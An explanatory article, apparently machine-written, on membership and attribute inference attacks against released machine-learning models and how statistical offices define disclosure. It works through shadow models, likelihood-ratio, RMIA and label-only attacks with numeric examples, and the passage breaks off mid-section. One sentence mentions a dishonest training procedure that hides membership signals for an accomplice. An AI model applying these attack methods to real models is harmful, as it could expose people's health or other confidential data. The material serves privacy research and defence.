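# Membership and attribute inference attacks on released machine-learning models, and how disclosure risk is defined for them

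## What a released model contains and what disclosure means

Developers train a machine-learning model by using an automatic procedure to adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. In medicine, taxation or policing, the examples are records about people, and sharing the model or putting it online may reveal facts about them. Researchers study two main attacks that extract such facts. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given person's record was among the examples. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker partly knows a record and uses the model to guess a missing value. The success of either attack depends on what the model contains and what the attacker can do with it. Whether the result counts as a breach depends on the definition of "disclosure", a term that statistical offices used for published tables long before anyone applied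 it to models.

### A model trained on patients

Suppose a hospital wants to predict heart disease from a patient's age, weight, blood pressure and smoking. It starts with the records of past patients whose diagnoses doctors know. These records are the training data, and the diagnosis in each is its label. This example uses four invented patients.

| Age | Weight (kg) | Blood pressure | Smoker | Heart disease (label) |
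|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 88 | 150 | yes | yes |
| 55 | 95 | 142 | no | no |
| 78 | 64 | 160 | yes | yes |
| 41 | 70 | 118 | no | yes |

One of the simplest models for the job, logistic regression, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

z = −10 + 0.08 × age + 0.02 × weight + 0.02 × blood pressure + 0.7 × smoker

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The variable "smoker" is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers. The five numbers in the first line are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them to bring p close to 1 for patients with the disease and close to 0 for the others. After training, a doctor can enter a new patient's details. This request is called a query, and the probability returned with the predicted label is called a confidence score. For a 62-year-old smoker who weighs 88 kilos and has a blood pressure of 150, z is 0.42 and the model gives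 a 60% probability of heart disease. For a non-smoker with the same age, weight and blood pressure, the probability is 43%.

The last patient in the table is a fairly young non-smoker with normal blood pressure who nevertheless has heart disease. The formula gives this patient a 5% chance of the disease because five parameters are too few to fit one unusual person separately from the rest. A model with thousands of parameters might give 95% for exactly this combination of values and 5% for a near-identical patient of 42. Such a model is overfitted, meaning that it reproduces the quirks of its training data and does badly on anyone new. Small training sets and needlessly large models make overfitting more likely. Developers check for it by keeping some records out of training and comparing the model's accuracy on those records with its accuracy on the training data.

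### Query access and full access

An attacker with query access ("black-box" access) can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with full access ("white-box" access) also has the model file and can read its parameters.

*Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the contents of a saved model file for readers in health research. The file contains the model's parameters and its architecture, which in a neural network means the number of layers and the connections between them. Many files also include the settings that the developer chose, and sometimes the names of the variables in the training data. Some, especially those of neural networks, save the state of training when it stopped so that someone can resume it. A few kinds of model also contain records from the training data.

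Query access to a simple model can amount to nearly full access. In the hospital's formula, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) equals z. The two queries above differ only in smoking, so subtracting one logarithm from the other gives the weight on smoking. The result, ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.43/0.57) ≈ 0.69, differs from the true 0.7 only because of rounding. Five well-chosen queries give five equations in five unknowns, which can be solved to recover the whole model. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues describe this attack on logistic regression, and note that an attacker who only wants a working imitation can record many answers and train a new model on them.

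### What staff check before results leave

The hospital's researchers may well have to build their model inside a trusted research environment, a secure facility where approved people analyse confidential data. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the main product of the British GRAIMATTER project, sets out the usual conditions. Researchers take training and sign declarations. They see only the variables their question needs, with names replaced by codes, and they cannot use the internet or copy anything out. National statistical institutes began with supervised rooms on their own premises, but many now let researchers log in from elsewhere, sending images of the screen to the remote computer instead of the data. Researchers must first submit anything they want to take out, such as a table or graph for a journal article, to the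 staff.

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the reference work of European statistical offices, says that a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation from released data. It distinguishes two types. In identity disclosure, someone connects a respondent's identity with "a disseminated data record containing confidential information". In attribute disclosure, someone connects a respondent with a particular value, which may appear in the released data or be estimated from them.

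If the hospital published the four records above, a colleague who knew the 41-year-old's age, weight and smoking habits could identify that person's row. This is identity disclosure, and because the row includes a diagnosis, it is also attribute disclosure. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that either can happen without the other. Identifying someone's record discloses no confidential attribute if the record contains none. If several released records match a neighbour equally well and all of them show heart disease, the neighbour's diagnosis is disclosed even though nobody can tell which record is theirs.

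*Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) explains that disclosure from tables usually comes from an empty cell. Suppose a table of the hospital's patients has a zero for smokers over 80 without heart disease. Anyone who knows that a certain 83-year-old smoker is in the table can infer that this person has heart disease, as does every other smoker over 80 in the table. Statisticians call this class disclosure. The glossary has a separate entry for what people can infer about someone from general statistical relationships. It says that statistical institutes mostly don't try to prevent such inferences, because they publish data to help users find these relationships.

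The working rules follow from these definitions. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service, which gives researchers access to health and social care data, refuses any table with a count under 10. Its *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) permit a zero only where no other value was possible, such as the number of COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018. UK LLC, a British collaboration that links long-running population studies, excludes every count below 10, including zeros, under its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rules.

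Checkers also have to consider what someone could learn by subtracting one released figure from another. If one table shows 57 smokers with heart disease among all patients, and an earlier one shows 56 among patients under 90, then exactly one patient aged 90 or over smokes and has the disease. For this reason, reviewers at an NHS facility in the north of England compare each request with earlier releases. *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025) requires researchers there to submit even a single number that they could easily memorise.

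### Why regression coefficients pass and large models do not

Checking every figure this way takes time, so staff sort statistics by type. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) explains the division into "unsafe" and "safe" statistics. Someone must examine each request for unsafe statistics, such as frequency tables, while safe ones need only brief administrative checks. The slides of Safe Researcher Training (2025), a British course, use the milder labels "high review" and "low review".

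Regression coefficients are on the safe list. Each coefficient depends on all the records, so in practice none identifies a single person. If one patient joins the data, every coefficient changes, and subtracting the old results from the new ones does not isolate that patient.

The exception is a regression on only one or two yes/no variables, which is really a table of averages. In a regression of blood pressure on smoking alone, for example, the constant is the average among non-smokers, say 131, and the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' averages, say 40. If the data include only one smoker, that person's blood pressure was 171. A checker can spot such regressions easily, and the Honest Broker Service wants the constant removed from them or a table of counts added. It also insists on more than 10 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of records minus the number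 of estimated parameters, and on the removal of residuals. A residual is the difference between a patient's real value and the predicted one, so anyone who has the formula and knows the patient's other details can add the residual to the prediction and recover the real value. Ritchie once wanted researchers to withhold at least one coefficient from every regression, but dropped the idea because the dangerous situations rarely arise in practice.

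Ritchie and colleagues do not think a machine-learning model belongs on the safe list, though they acknowledge that it looks similar to the outputs there. A model consists of summary parameters from a complicated calculation over all the records, and one extra record should change all of them.

One reason is that machine-learning models are much larger. A very large statistical model might have a hundred or so coefficients, while a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters in a binary file that no person can read. Another is that the two are built for different purposes. A statistician fits the heart-disease regression to find out whether smoking matters in general, while someone building a predictive model wants the right answer for each patient and may use a very large number of parameters to get it. Some of those parameters end up fitting exceptional patients like the 41-year-old,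 which makes those patients the easiest to target.

An example in DARE UK's paper shows how inspection can miss a disclosure risk. A decision tree sorts patients by questions such as "over 60?" and "smoker?" until each lands in a final group, or leaf. A member of staff can check one tree to make sure no leaf contains a single person. But many models are forests of hundreds of trees. A leaf in one tree may hold 25 patients and a leaf in another 30, with just one patient in both, so the forest can single out that patient even though every tree passes the check.

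Ritchie and colleagues consider the objection that a model's predictions are only predictions, so a model that does not exactly represent any patient could be treated like a regression with more coefficients. They answer that this depends on what disclosure means, which the traditional guidance never defined precisely. Checkers could recognise a disclosive table by looking at it, but they cannot judge a model that way, so they must rely on calculated measures of risk, and nobody has agreed what level is acceptable. This seems to describe the checkers' difficulty accurately, though it does not show that any particular model is dangerous.

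The Dundee group behind much of this work interviewed 14 British and 6 foreign trusted research environments and found no mature process for checking models in any of them. As a precaution, the NHS facility whose policy Ball drew up does not currently release any trained AI models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) notes that when a model is never released, other scientists cannot reproduce results that depend on it.

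### Models that store their training records

In one situation nobody needs an attack, because the records are in the file. A nearest-neighbour model predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so it has to keep them. A support vector machine, a popular and accurate type of classifier, keeps some of them. In its common form it scores a new patient x by comparison with stored patients:

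score(x) = w₁K(x₁, x) + w₂K(x₂, x) + … + b

Each xᵢ is the complete record of a training patient, K measures how similar two patients are, and wᵢ is a weight. Training keeps the patients who lie near the border between the two outcomes or on the wrong side of it, and gives the rest a weight of zero. The sign of each remaining weight shows which outcome that patient had, so someone with full access to the model can read these patients' records and outcomes.

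The GRAIMATTER team illustrated this with a hypothetical case built on a real, anonymised dataset that was already public. Researchers train a support vector machine to predict whether patients will survive a hospital admission and ask to take it out of the secure environment. The staff open the file, find exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records, and ask the researchers to remove them. The researchers correctly reply that the model cannot work without those records, as the formula shows. The remaining options are to train a different kind of model (or a version that adds random noise for protection), or to keep the model on a secure server and let outsiders send it a limited number of queries.

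Under the definitions of official statistics, releasing the file would clearly be a disclosure, because it contains 441 individual records with names replaced by codes but ages and diagnoses intact. The story is an illustration, and the team's 2022 literature search found no actual data breach from a trained model. But the mistake is easy to make, because researchers may not know that their model contains data, and checkers cannot always tell data from parameters. Ritchie and colleagues print the stored form of a linear regression on four observations, and it includes all four observations.

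### Leaks that show only in behaviour

A model file that contains no records can still reveal information about the people whose data trained it. Another GRAIMATTER scenario, which uses synthetic data, concerns a model that predicts which drug users are heading for insolvency, so that charities can step in early. The people in the study were promised anonymity. A recruitment agency obtains the model and enters the details of several people who have said publicly that they took part. Their scores are all close to 75% or 25%, while scores for people outside the study lie between 49.8% and 50.8%. The agency then runs its job applicants through the model and rejects anyone who scores near 75% or 25%, assuming they were in the study and so use drugs.

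The agency is not interested in insolvency and never opens the file. A score of 75% is unremarkable by itself but informative when compared with the scores of people who were not in the training data. The sensitive fact, drug use, is neither an input nor an output of the model. The agency infers it from the person's participation in the study. Domingo-Ferrer treats this as a third type of disclosure, membership disclosure, which is weaker than the older two unless, as here, everyone in the training data shares the same sensitive condition.

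Data holders have begun to warn researchers about this effect. The *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) sets out a procedure for taking models out of another English facility, the Eastern England Secure Data Environment. It says the procedure is needed because models may behave differently for people whose data trained them. The insolvency model is an extreme example. It outputs "50%" for almost everyone outside its training data, so it would be useless to a charity, and a developer who tested it on held-out records would see at once how badly it had overfitted. In a model that works, scores for people inside and outside the training data would overlap, and the agency could no longer tell by eye which applicants were in the training data.

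## Membership inference: was this record used in training?

When scores for people inside and outside the training data overlap, an attacker will sometimes be wrong, so researchers measure how much better than guessing the attacker can do. They use a method from cryptography, describing the attack as a game with fixed rules and counting how often the attacker wins.

### The rules of the game

A trainer and an attacker play the membership game in four steps.

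1. The trainer draws a set of records from a population, such as a hospital's patients, and picks one more record that both players know in full, say that of the 62-year-old smoker with heart disease.
2. The trainer tosses a coin. On heads the smoker's record joins the training data, and on tails it stays out.
3. The trainer trains the target model in the same way whatever the coin showed.
4. The attacker examines the model, through queries or with full access, and declares the record a member or a non-member.

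The attacker already holds the whole record, including the diagnosis, so a win reveals only whether the record was in the training data. In most versions, the attacker also knows how the developers trained the model and can collect other records from the same population. In an early version, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018), one model is trained and a coin flip determines whether the attacker receives a record from its training data or a fresh one. The version above instead keeps the record fixed and changes the model, which suits questions about a particular person. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* also frames the attack as a choice between two populations of models, those trained with the record and those trained without it.

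The models within each population differ because many training procedures use random numbers and the other records vary from one training set to the next. A hundred models trained with the smoker's record will therefore give that patient a hundred slightly different probabilities, and so will a hundred models trained without it. The attacker makes mistakes where the two ranges overlap.

Suppose the players repeat the game 1,000 times and the coin lands on heads 500 times. The attacker flags 300 of the 500 members and 200 of the 500 non-members. The true positive rate, the share of members correctly flagged, is 60%. The false positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, is 40%. We need both rates to judge an attack, because an attacker who said "member" every time would have a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

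Nearly every attack computes a score for the record and flags it as a member if the score passes a cutoff. A stricter cutoff catches fewer members but also wrongly flags fewer non-members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reports that researchers now agree on judging an attack by how many members it catches when it wrongly flags at most about one non-member in a thousand. The coin flip that decides membership in the game also makes attacks look more effective than they would be in practice, where most people an attacker might check were never in the training data.

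### One person in a pool of DNA

Geneticists discovered membership inference before anyone tried it on machine-learning models. To find the genetic causes of a disease, they compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. At each position a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, so the variant's frequency in that person is 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers used to publish each variant's average frequency among their patients, partly because they believed that no individual could be identified from an average over so many people.

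Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it does not. They were working on a forensic problem, whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that many people have left behind. For each position j they computed

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own frequency, Pop is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is the frequency in the mixture. D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. If the variant has a frequency of 0.300 in the reference population and 0.310 in the mixture, someone with two copies gets D = 0.700 − 0.690 = +0.010, and someone with none gets −0.010.

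One position proves nothing, because chance makes the mixture differ from the reference population everywhere. But for a person who is absent from the mixture the positive and negative values cancel out, while a person who is present has pulled every frequency very slightly towards their own. The test therefore averages D over all s positions and divides by its standard error:

T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

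In a pool of 1,000 people, a member's D might average 0.0003 and vary randomly by about 0.01 from one position to the next. With 100 positions, T is 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 50,000 independent positions, T is nearly 7, a value that would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

Homer and colleagues tried the method on laboratory mixtures of DNA. Some contained equal amounts from 41 or 47 people. Others added 184 more people, which reduced each person of interest's share to around 0.2% of the total. Among the 86 people tested, the method identified every member of these large mixtures and flagged nobody who was absent. It separated members from non-members just as well with 50,000 positions as with about 500,000. In mixtures of only two people, it also flagged parents and children of a contributor, so an attacker without a person's DNA might be able to use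 a relative's.

In the terms of the game, the published frequencies are the target model, the person's DNA profile is the record, and the reference population shows roughly what the frequencies would be without that person. The leak comes from publishing hundreds of thousands of frequencies about the same people, since each one alone is as harmless as a regression coefficient.

Two follow-up studies qualified the result. The statistician Bruce Weir summarised them in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009), a collection of five viewpoints. Braun and colleagues found that the test seldom identifies a non-member as a member but may miss many members. They also found it sensitive to correlations between neighbouring positions and to differences between the mixture and the reference population. Visscher and Hill rebuilt the test as a likelihood ratio, which divides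 the probability of seeing a person's DNA profile if the person is in the sample by the probability if the person is not. The ratio separates members from non-members well when there are many positions or few people in the sample.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) acted before these refinements appeared, removing the pooled results of individual studies from the public parts of its databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper by Homer and colleagues came out. Researchers could still get the results, but had to apply and promise to protect them as they would individual records. According to an NIH fact sheet (2008), the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston had taken similar data down. NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data, and noted that an attacker would need a detailed genetic profile of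 the target, with at least 10,000 positions, from some other source.

The editors who introduced the five viewpoints reported reactions ranging from "too little, too late" to complaints about a heavy-handed response to a minimal risk. Weir thought the follow-up calculations confirmed that the restrictions were wise. The geneticist Martin Bobrow also wanted to keep them for now, and proposed legal penalties for anyone who deliberately re-identifies participants. George Church, another geneticist, argued that researchers should stop promising anonymity they cannot guarantee and recruit volunteers who agree in advance to full disclosure.

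### Flagging records that the model fits too well

A machine-learning model gives an attacker a more direct clue, because training adjusts it to lower its average loss on the training records. The loss measures how badly the model does on a record. It is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For a patient with heart disease, the loss is 0.02 if the model gives a 98% chance of heart disease, 0.51 if it gives 60%, and 3.0 if it gives 5%.

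In one of the simplest attacks, proposed by Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes a record's loss and flags the record as training data if the loss is below the average training loss, which developers may publish. If that average is 0.10, the attacker flags every record whose true label gets a probability above about 90%. The attack takes one query per record and no extra models.

An even cruder attacker can guess that every record the model labels correctly was used in training. The true positive rate then equals the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false positive rate equals its accuracy on other records. If the model correctly labels 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the two rates differ by 19 percentage points.

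Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose the loss can never exceed some maximum B, and the attacker says "non-member" with probability loss/B. Members then get flagged at a rate of 1 − (average loss on members)/B, and non-members at a rate of 1 − (average loss on non-members)/B. Subtracting gives

true positive rate − false positive rate = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

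The right-hand side measures overfitting, so any overfitted model gives this attacker some advantage over guessing. A model that does almost as well on new records as on its training records can still reveal membership. The same paper describes a dishonest training procedure that hides signs of membership in such a model for an accomplice to read.

A single confidence cutoff works poorly because some people are easier to predict than others. Almost any sensible model will be confident that the hospital's 78-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has heart disease, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data. For the 41-year-old non-smoker with heart disease, a model that never trained on the record might give 20% and a model that did might give 60%. That difference is strong evidence of membership, yet a cutoff of 90% flags the 78-year-old and misses the 41-year-old. The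 attack therefore wrongly flags typical people as members and misses unusual ones, whose records change the model most.

### Shadow models

An attacker who wants something better than a fixed cutoff has to know how models of this kind treat members and non-members, and cannot find out from the target alone, because its training data are secret. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by practising on imitations. The attacker

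1. collects records that resemble the target's training data;
2. trains several shadow models on some of these records, using the same kind of model as the target, and keeps the other records out;
3. sends all the records to the shadow models and notes the probabilities that come back, marking each set "in" or "out";
4. trains a further model, the attack model, to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers;
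5. queries the target with the record of interest and passes the answer to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each label, since a model may be generally more certain about some labels than others. They also considered attackers who have no real records. Such an attacker can generate random records and keep changing them until the target model labels them with high confidence, or can build records from published statistics such as the share of people with each characteristic. An attacker with an imperfect copy of the real data can use that instead, and the team tested this by altering 10% or 20% of the values.

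The results drew wide attention because some of the attacked models came from commercial services run by Google and Amazon, which at the time would train a model on any data a customer uploaded. The researchers uploaded 10,000 shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer and attacked the resulting models. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, Google's model was badly overfitted. It correctly classified nearly all its training records but only about two thirds of other records.

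Shadow models let the attacker learn a better rule than a guessed cutoff, but this version of the attack still applies the same rule to every record with a given label. This is a weakness because, as Preen and Smith explain in their paper on tree-based models, a good model will be confident in any region where nearly all records have the same label, even about records it never trained on.

### The likelihood ratio attack

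The solution is to estimate how the model should treat this particular record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) does this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), whose logic is close to that of the test Visscher and Hill proposed for DNA. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without, and checks which half the target model resembles.

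Suppose the target gives the 62-year-old smoker's true diagnosis a confidence of 0.98, and the attacker has trained eight shadow models.

| Shadow model | Record in its training data? | Confidence in the true diagnosis | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.948 | 2.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.994 | 5.1 |
| 3 | yes | 0.971 | 3.5 |
| 4 | yes | 0.989 | 4.5 |
| 5 | no | 0.711 | 0.9 |
| 6 | no | 0.957 | 3.1 |
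| 7 | no | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| 8 | no | 0.924 | 2.5 |

The last column contains ln(p / (1 − p)), the same logarithm that recovered z from the hospital's formula. Probabilities bunch up just below 1, so they are hard to compare. Their log-odds are more spread out and roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the attacker can describe each group of models by a mean and a standard deviation. Here the log-odds have a mean of 4 for models trained with the record and 2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each group.

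The target's confidence of 0.98 has log-odds of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The attacker compares the height of the two normal curves at that point:

with the record: exp(−(3.89 − 4)² / 2) = 0.994

without the record: exp(−(3.89 − 2)² / 2) = 0.167

likelihood ratio = 0.994 / 0.167 ≈ 6

Both curves have the same constant in front, so it cancels in their ratio. A target that trained on this record is about six times as likely to produce such an answer as one that did not. In the coin game, where both cases are equally likely at the start, the probability of membership is 6/7, or 86%. If the attacker flagged this patient as a member whenever the log-odds reached 3.89, the true positive rate would be 54% and the false positive rate 3%.

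The same confidence can be different evidence of membership for someone else, which a fixed cutoff does not take into account. Suppose the shadow models nearly always give high confidence for the 78-year-old smoker, with a mean of 4.3 among those trained with the record and 4.0 among those trained without it. A target confidence of 0.98 then gives a ratio of 0.93, which is very slight evidence against membership.

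On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The loss threshold identified practically none at that rate, though it did better than random guessing on average.

LiRA's drawback is that it requires training many shadow models. Preen and Smith put the usual number at 50 to 100, and Carlini and colleagues used 256 for their main experiments on photographs. The attacker can reduce the work by training each shadow model on a random half of their records. Each record is then in about half of the models, so the same models can be used to test every record. But to check somebody new later, the attacker has to train new models that include the new record. Carlini and colleagues therefore also describe an "offline" version, which uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual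 the target model's answer would be for a non-member. In the smoker's case, only about 3% of such models would give log-odds as high as 3.89. The offline version takes less computation but loses information, because the attacker no longer knows what a member's score should look like.

### Making do with one or two models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the computation further. Their robust membership inference attack (RMIA) uses only one or two reference models, which are too few to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each record. Instead, it compares each record with many others from the same population.

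For each record, the attacker divides the target's confidence by the average confidence of the shadow models, which the paper calls reference models. If the target gives the 41-year-old's true diagnosis 0.60 and the reference models give it 0.20 on average, the ratio is 3. The attacker then computes this ratio for other patients and checks whether the 41-year-old's is at least, say, twice theirs.

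| Comparison patient | Target | Reference average | Ratio | 3 divided by this ratio | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.0 | yes |
| B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.3 | yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 2.4 | yes |
| D | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.1 | yes |
| E | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.5 | no |

The 41-year-old passes four of the five comparisons, for a score of 0.8. A real attack would use many more comparison records and flag the patient if the score passed a cutoff. The comparisons guard against the common mistake of treating a model's general confidence as evidence of membership. If the target is more confident than the reference models about everybody, every ratio rises and the 41-year-old's no longer stands out.

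Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that with one or two reference models, RMIA caught more members than LiRA did with the same number. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a method that needs no shadow models, in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*. The attacker takes records known to be outside the training data and uses them to train one additional model, which predicts from a person's characteristics how high a non-member's score is likely to be. The attacker then flags a record as a member if it scores above, for example, the 99th percentile for people with the same characteristics.

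The computation an attack requires protects some models more than others. Jebreel and colleagues rate an attack as computationally demanding if it needs two or more additional models, and as disproportionate if it takes at least as much computation as training the target. They appeal to the EU's data-protection regulation, under which risk assessors should consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including time and money. This argument is persuasive for a neural network that took weeks to train, but much less so for the models that often come out of a trusted research environment. A laptop can train a regression or a random forest on a few thousand patients in seconds, and a hundred of them in minutes.

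### Attacks that need only the label

All these attacks rely on the confidence score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that hiding the score and returning only the label, "heart disease" or "no heart disease", does not stop an attacker who can send more queries.

The attacker makes many slightly altered copies of the record and counts how many the model labels correctly. The attacker might rotate a photograph slightly or shift it by a few pixels, or flip a few entries in a table of yes/no answers. For the 41-year-old, the copies might change the age by a year or two and the weight by a few kilos. Training tends to push the border between the two labels away from the training records, so the model should label a member's copies correctly more often than a non-member's. If the model labels 14 of 20 copies "heart disease", and a shadow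 model that never trained on the record does so for only 3, the attacker flags the patient as a member. A variant that takes more work searches for the smallest change that flips the label and uses the size of that change as the score.

A severely overfitted model, such as the one that gave the 41-year-old a high probability and a near-identical 42-year-old a low one, can break the assumption behind the count. It would label nearly all the altered copies "no heart disease", and the low count would suggest that the record was not used in training. An attacker with a shadow model would soon notice that, in such models, a correct label for the record and wrong labels for nearly all its altered copies are a sign of membership.

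Defences that add small distortions to the confidence scores but leave the labels alone do nothing against label-only attacks, which ignore the scores. Capping queries helps more, at least against the attacks that need many altered copies of a record. Jebreel and colleagues consider more than 500 queries per person resource-intensive, and note that heavy querying makes an attacker easier to detect. But a cap does not guarantee protection, since Preen and Smith cite work in which a single query was enough in some cases.

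The game also handles altered copies awkwardly, because it counts only exact matches as members. Suppose a model trained on one photograph of a woman and the attacker holds another, taken from a different angle. The correct answer is "non-member", so an attack that flags her has made an error, although from her point of view it is right, because a picture of her was in the training data. Preen and Smith point to a proposal by Tao and Shokri to ask instead whether the model trained on anything within a certain distance of the record. That fits the concern about people better, but somebody has to define the distance separately for each kind of data.

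### When membership alone does harm

The attacker already has the whole record, so a successful attack can do harm only if being in the training data reveals something more about the person. DARE UK contrasts a trial of a new cancer drug, where learning that someone took part reveals a diagnosis, with a survey about educational outcomes, where it reveals very little.

One of its scenarios, again with synthetic data, shows how this might happen. Researchers train a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to a particular drug. They publish the method and put the model online for doctors to use. They don't know that one of the patients is a well-known Member of Parliament. Anyone can look up that this politician is a 62-year-old smoker who is overweight, diabetic and asthmatic and has slightly high blood pressure.

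An attacker invents a set of patients and uses the published method to train a copy of the model on some of them. The attacker then trains an attack model to distinguish patients inside the copy's training data from those outside it, based on the copy's confidence. The real model gives a politician a 93% chance of successful treatment. This forecast alone doesn't show that the politician had cancer, because the model would produce one for a healthy person too. From the forecast, the attack model estimates a 92% chance that the politician was in the study. Everyone in the study had cancer, so the attacker concludes that the politician has had it.

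The 92% estimate may be unreliable because it depends on how closely the invented patients resemble the real ones. It will also be too high if the attack model was trained on equal numbers of members and non-members, because few 62-year-olds with these conditions took part in any one study.

Jebreel and colleagues distinguish two ways in which membership can reveal something sensitive. The setting the data came from may be sensitive, as it is for the politician and the drug users. Or the record may contain a confidential value, and learning that the record was in the training data confirms that the value is real. For example, an attacker who has an unverified file about a neighbour's HIV status could use a hospital's model to check it.

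They nevertheless doubt that this happens often. Their main argument is about certainty. If the training data cover only part of a population, several people may share the characteristics the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly say the match is somebody else. If the data cover everyone, as a census does, the attacker learns nothing new from membership. They conclude that a real threat to confidential values requires conditions that rarely occur together.

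The argument works well for the politician. A large city may have several overweight 62-year-old smokers with diabetes and asthma, and the attack cannot tell them apart. The argument works less well when the attacker holds a detailed record. No two people other than identical twins share a DNA profile of 10,000 positions, and the same is probably true of a brain scan or a long list of purchases. Complete coverage also doesn't always make membership trivial. A registry that includes every HIV patient in a region covers its whole population, but outsiders don't know who belongs to that population, so revealing that someone is in the registry harms them by disclosing that they have HIV.

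Some attackers also need more certainty than others. A newspaper that wants to print the politician's diagnosis needs to be nearly sure. The recruitment agency can act on weaker evidence because it had promised the drug users nothing, has plenty of other applicants, and loses little by turning away someone who was never in the study. Even with an ordinary model, whose scores for members and non-members overlap, its method would put participants at a disadvantage. It would also reject non-members who happened to score like participants, so the false positives that a careful attacker counts as failures would be additional victims.

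Membership inference can also be part of other attacks. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe how extracting training data can be reduced to membership inference, because an attacker who can generate plausible candidates needs only a test that picks out the ones used in training. They also report that someone who can insert corrupted records into the training data can make the model more vulnerable to membership inference.

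On 1 November 2018, NIH (2018) announced that it would reopen public access to most of the pooled genetic results it had closed ten years earlier. In NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, two of its officials explained that such statistics had continued to appear in journals and other public databases during that decade. They knew of no reported case of anyone being matched to a study using these statistics, except in research designed to show that it was possible. NIH kept the restrictions for studies with particular privacy concerns, where membership itself reveals the most. The officials gave as examples studies of people from isolated areas and people with rare or stigmatising traits.

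The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried the method, since an insurer or employer who used it would have no reason to announce it. Still, NIH has continued in the same direction. Its December 2025 draft policy lists genomic summary results among the data that typically should not need controlled access (NIH, 2025).

NIH has treated trained models more strictly. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) covers generative models, which produce new text, images or data, trained on individual genetic records from NIH's restricted databases. NIH treats such a model, including its parameters, as derived from the data. Researchers may share it only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and may not keep it after the project ends. In a related notice, NIH calls this a temporary pause and explains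 that such models may memorise and leak their training data.

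## Attribute inference: filling in a missing value by querying the model

Attribute inference starts from an incomplete record. For example, a colleague who knows a patient's age, weight, blood pressure and diagnosis might query the hospital's model to find out whether the patient smokes.

### What the attacker must already know

*On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes attribute inference as a variant of the membership game. As in Yeom and colleagues' version, a coin toss decides whether the record comes from the training data or is a fresh one. The trainer blanks out one or more of its values and gives the attacker the rest, the true label and query access to the model. The attacker wins by guessing all the missing values correctly.

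The attack's score is its success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members. An attacker who guesses that a construction worker is a man will usually be right, but equally often for members and non-members, so the score is zero.

Most published attacks need every value in the record except the missing one. They also need a list of the values it could take, which is rarely hard to get because the model's query interface usually lists them. The true label can be harder to get, since a diagnosis, for example, is often as confidential as the missing value. Some attacks also use population data, either the share of people with each value or a sample of complete records from similar people.

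### Twenty queries about a politician

DARE UK's paper uses its fictional Member of Parliament for this attack too. A hospital has trained a model on 200 patients, half of them with cancer, to predict who will develop the disease. This time the attacker wants to learn the politician's weight and blood pressure, which are not public. The hospital sorts weight into four categories and blood pressure into five, so the record has 4 × 5 = 20 possible versions, and the attacker queries the model with each.

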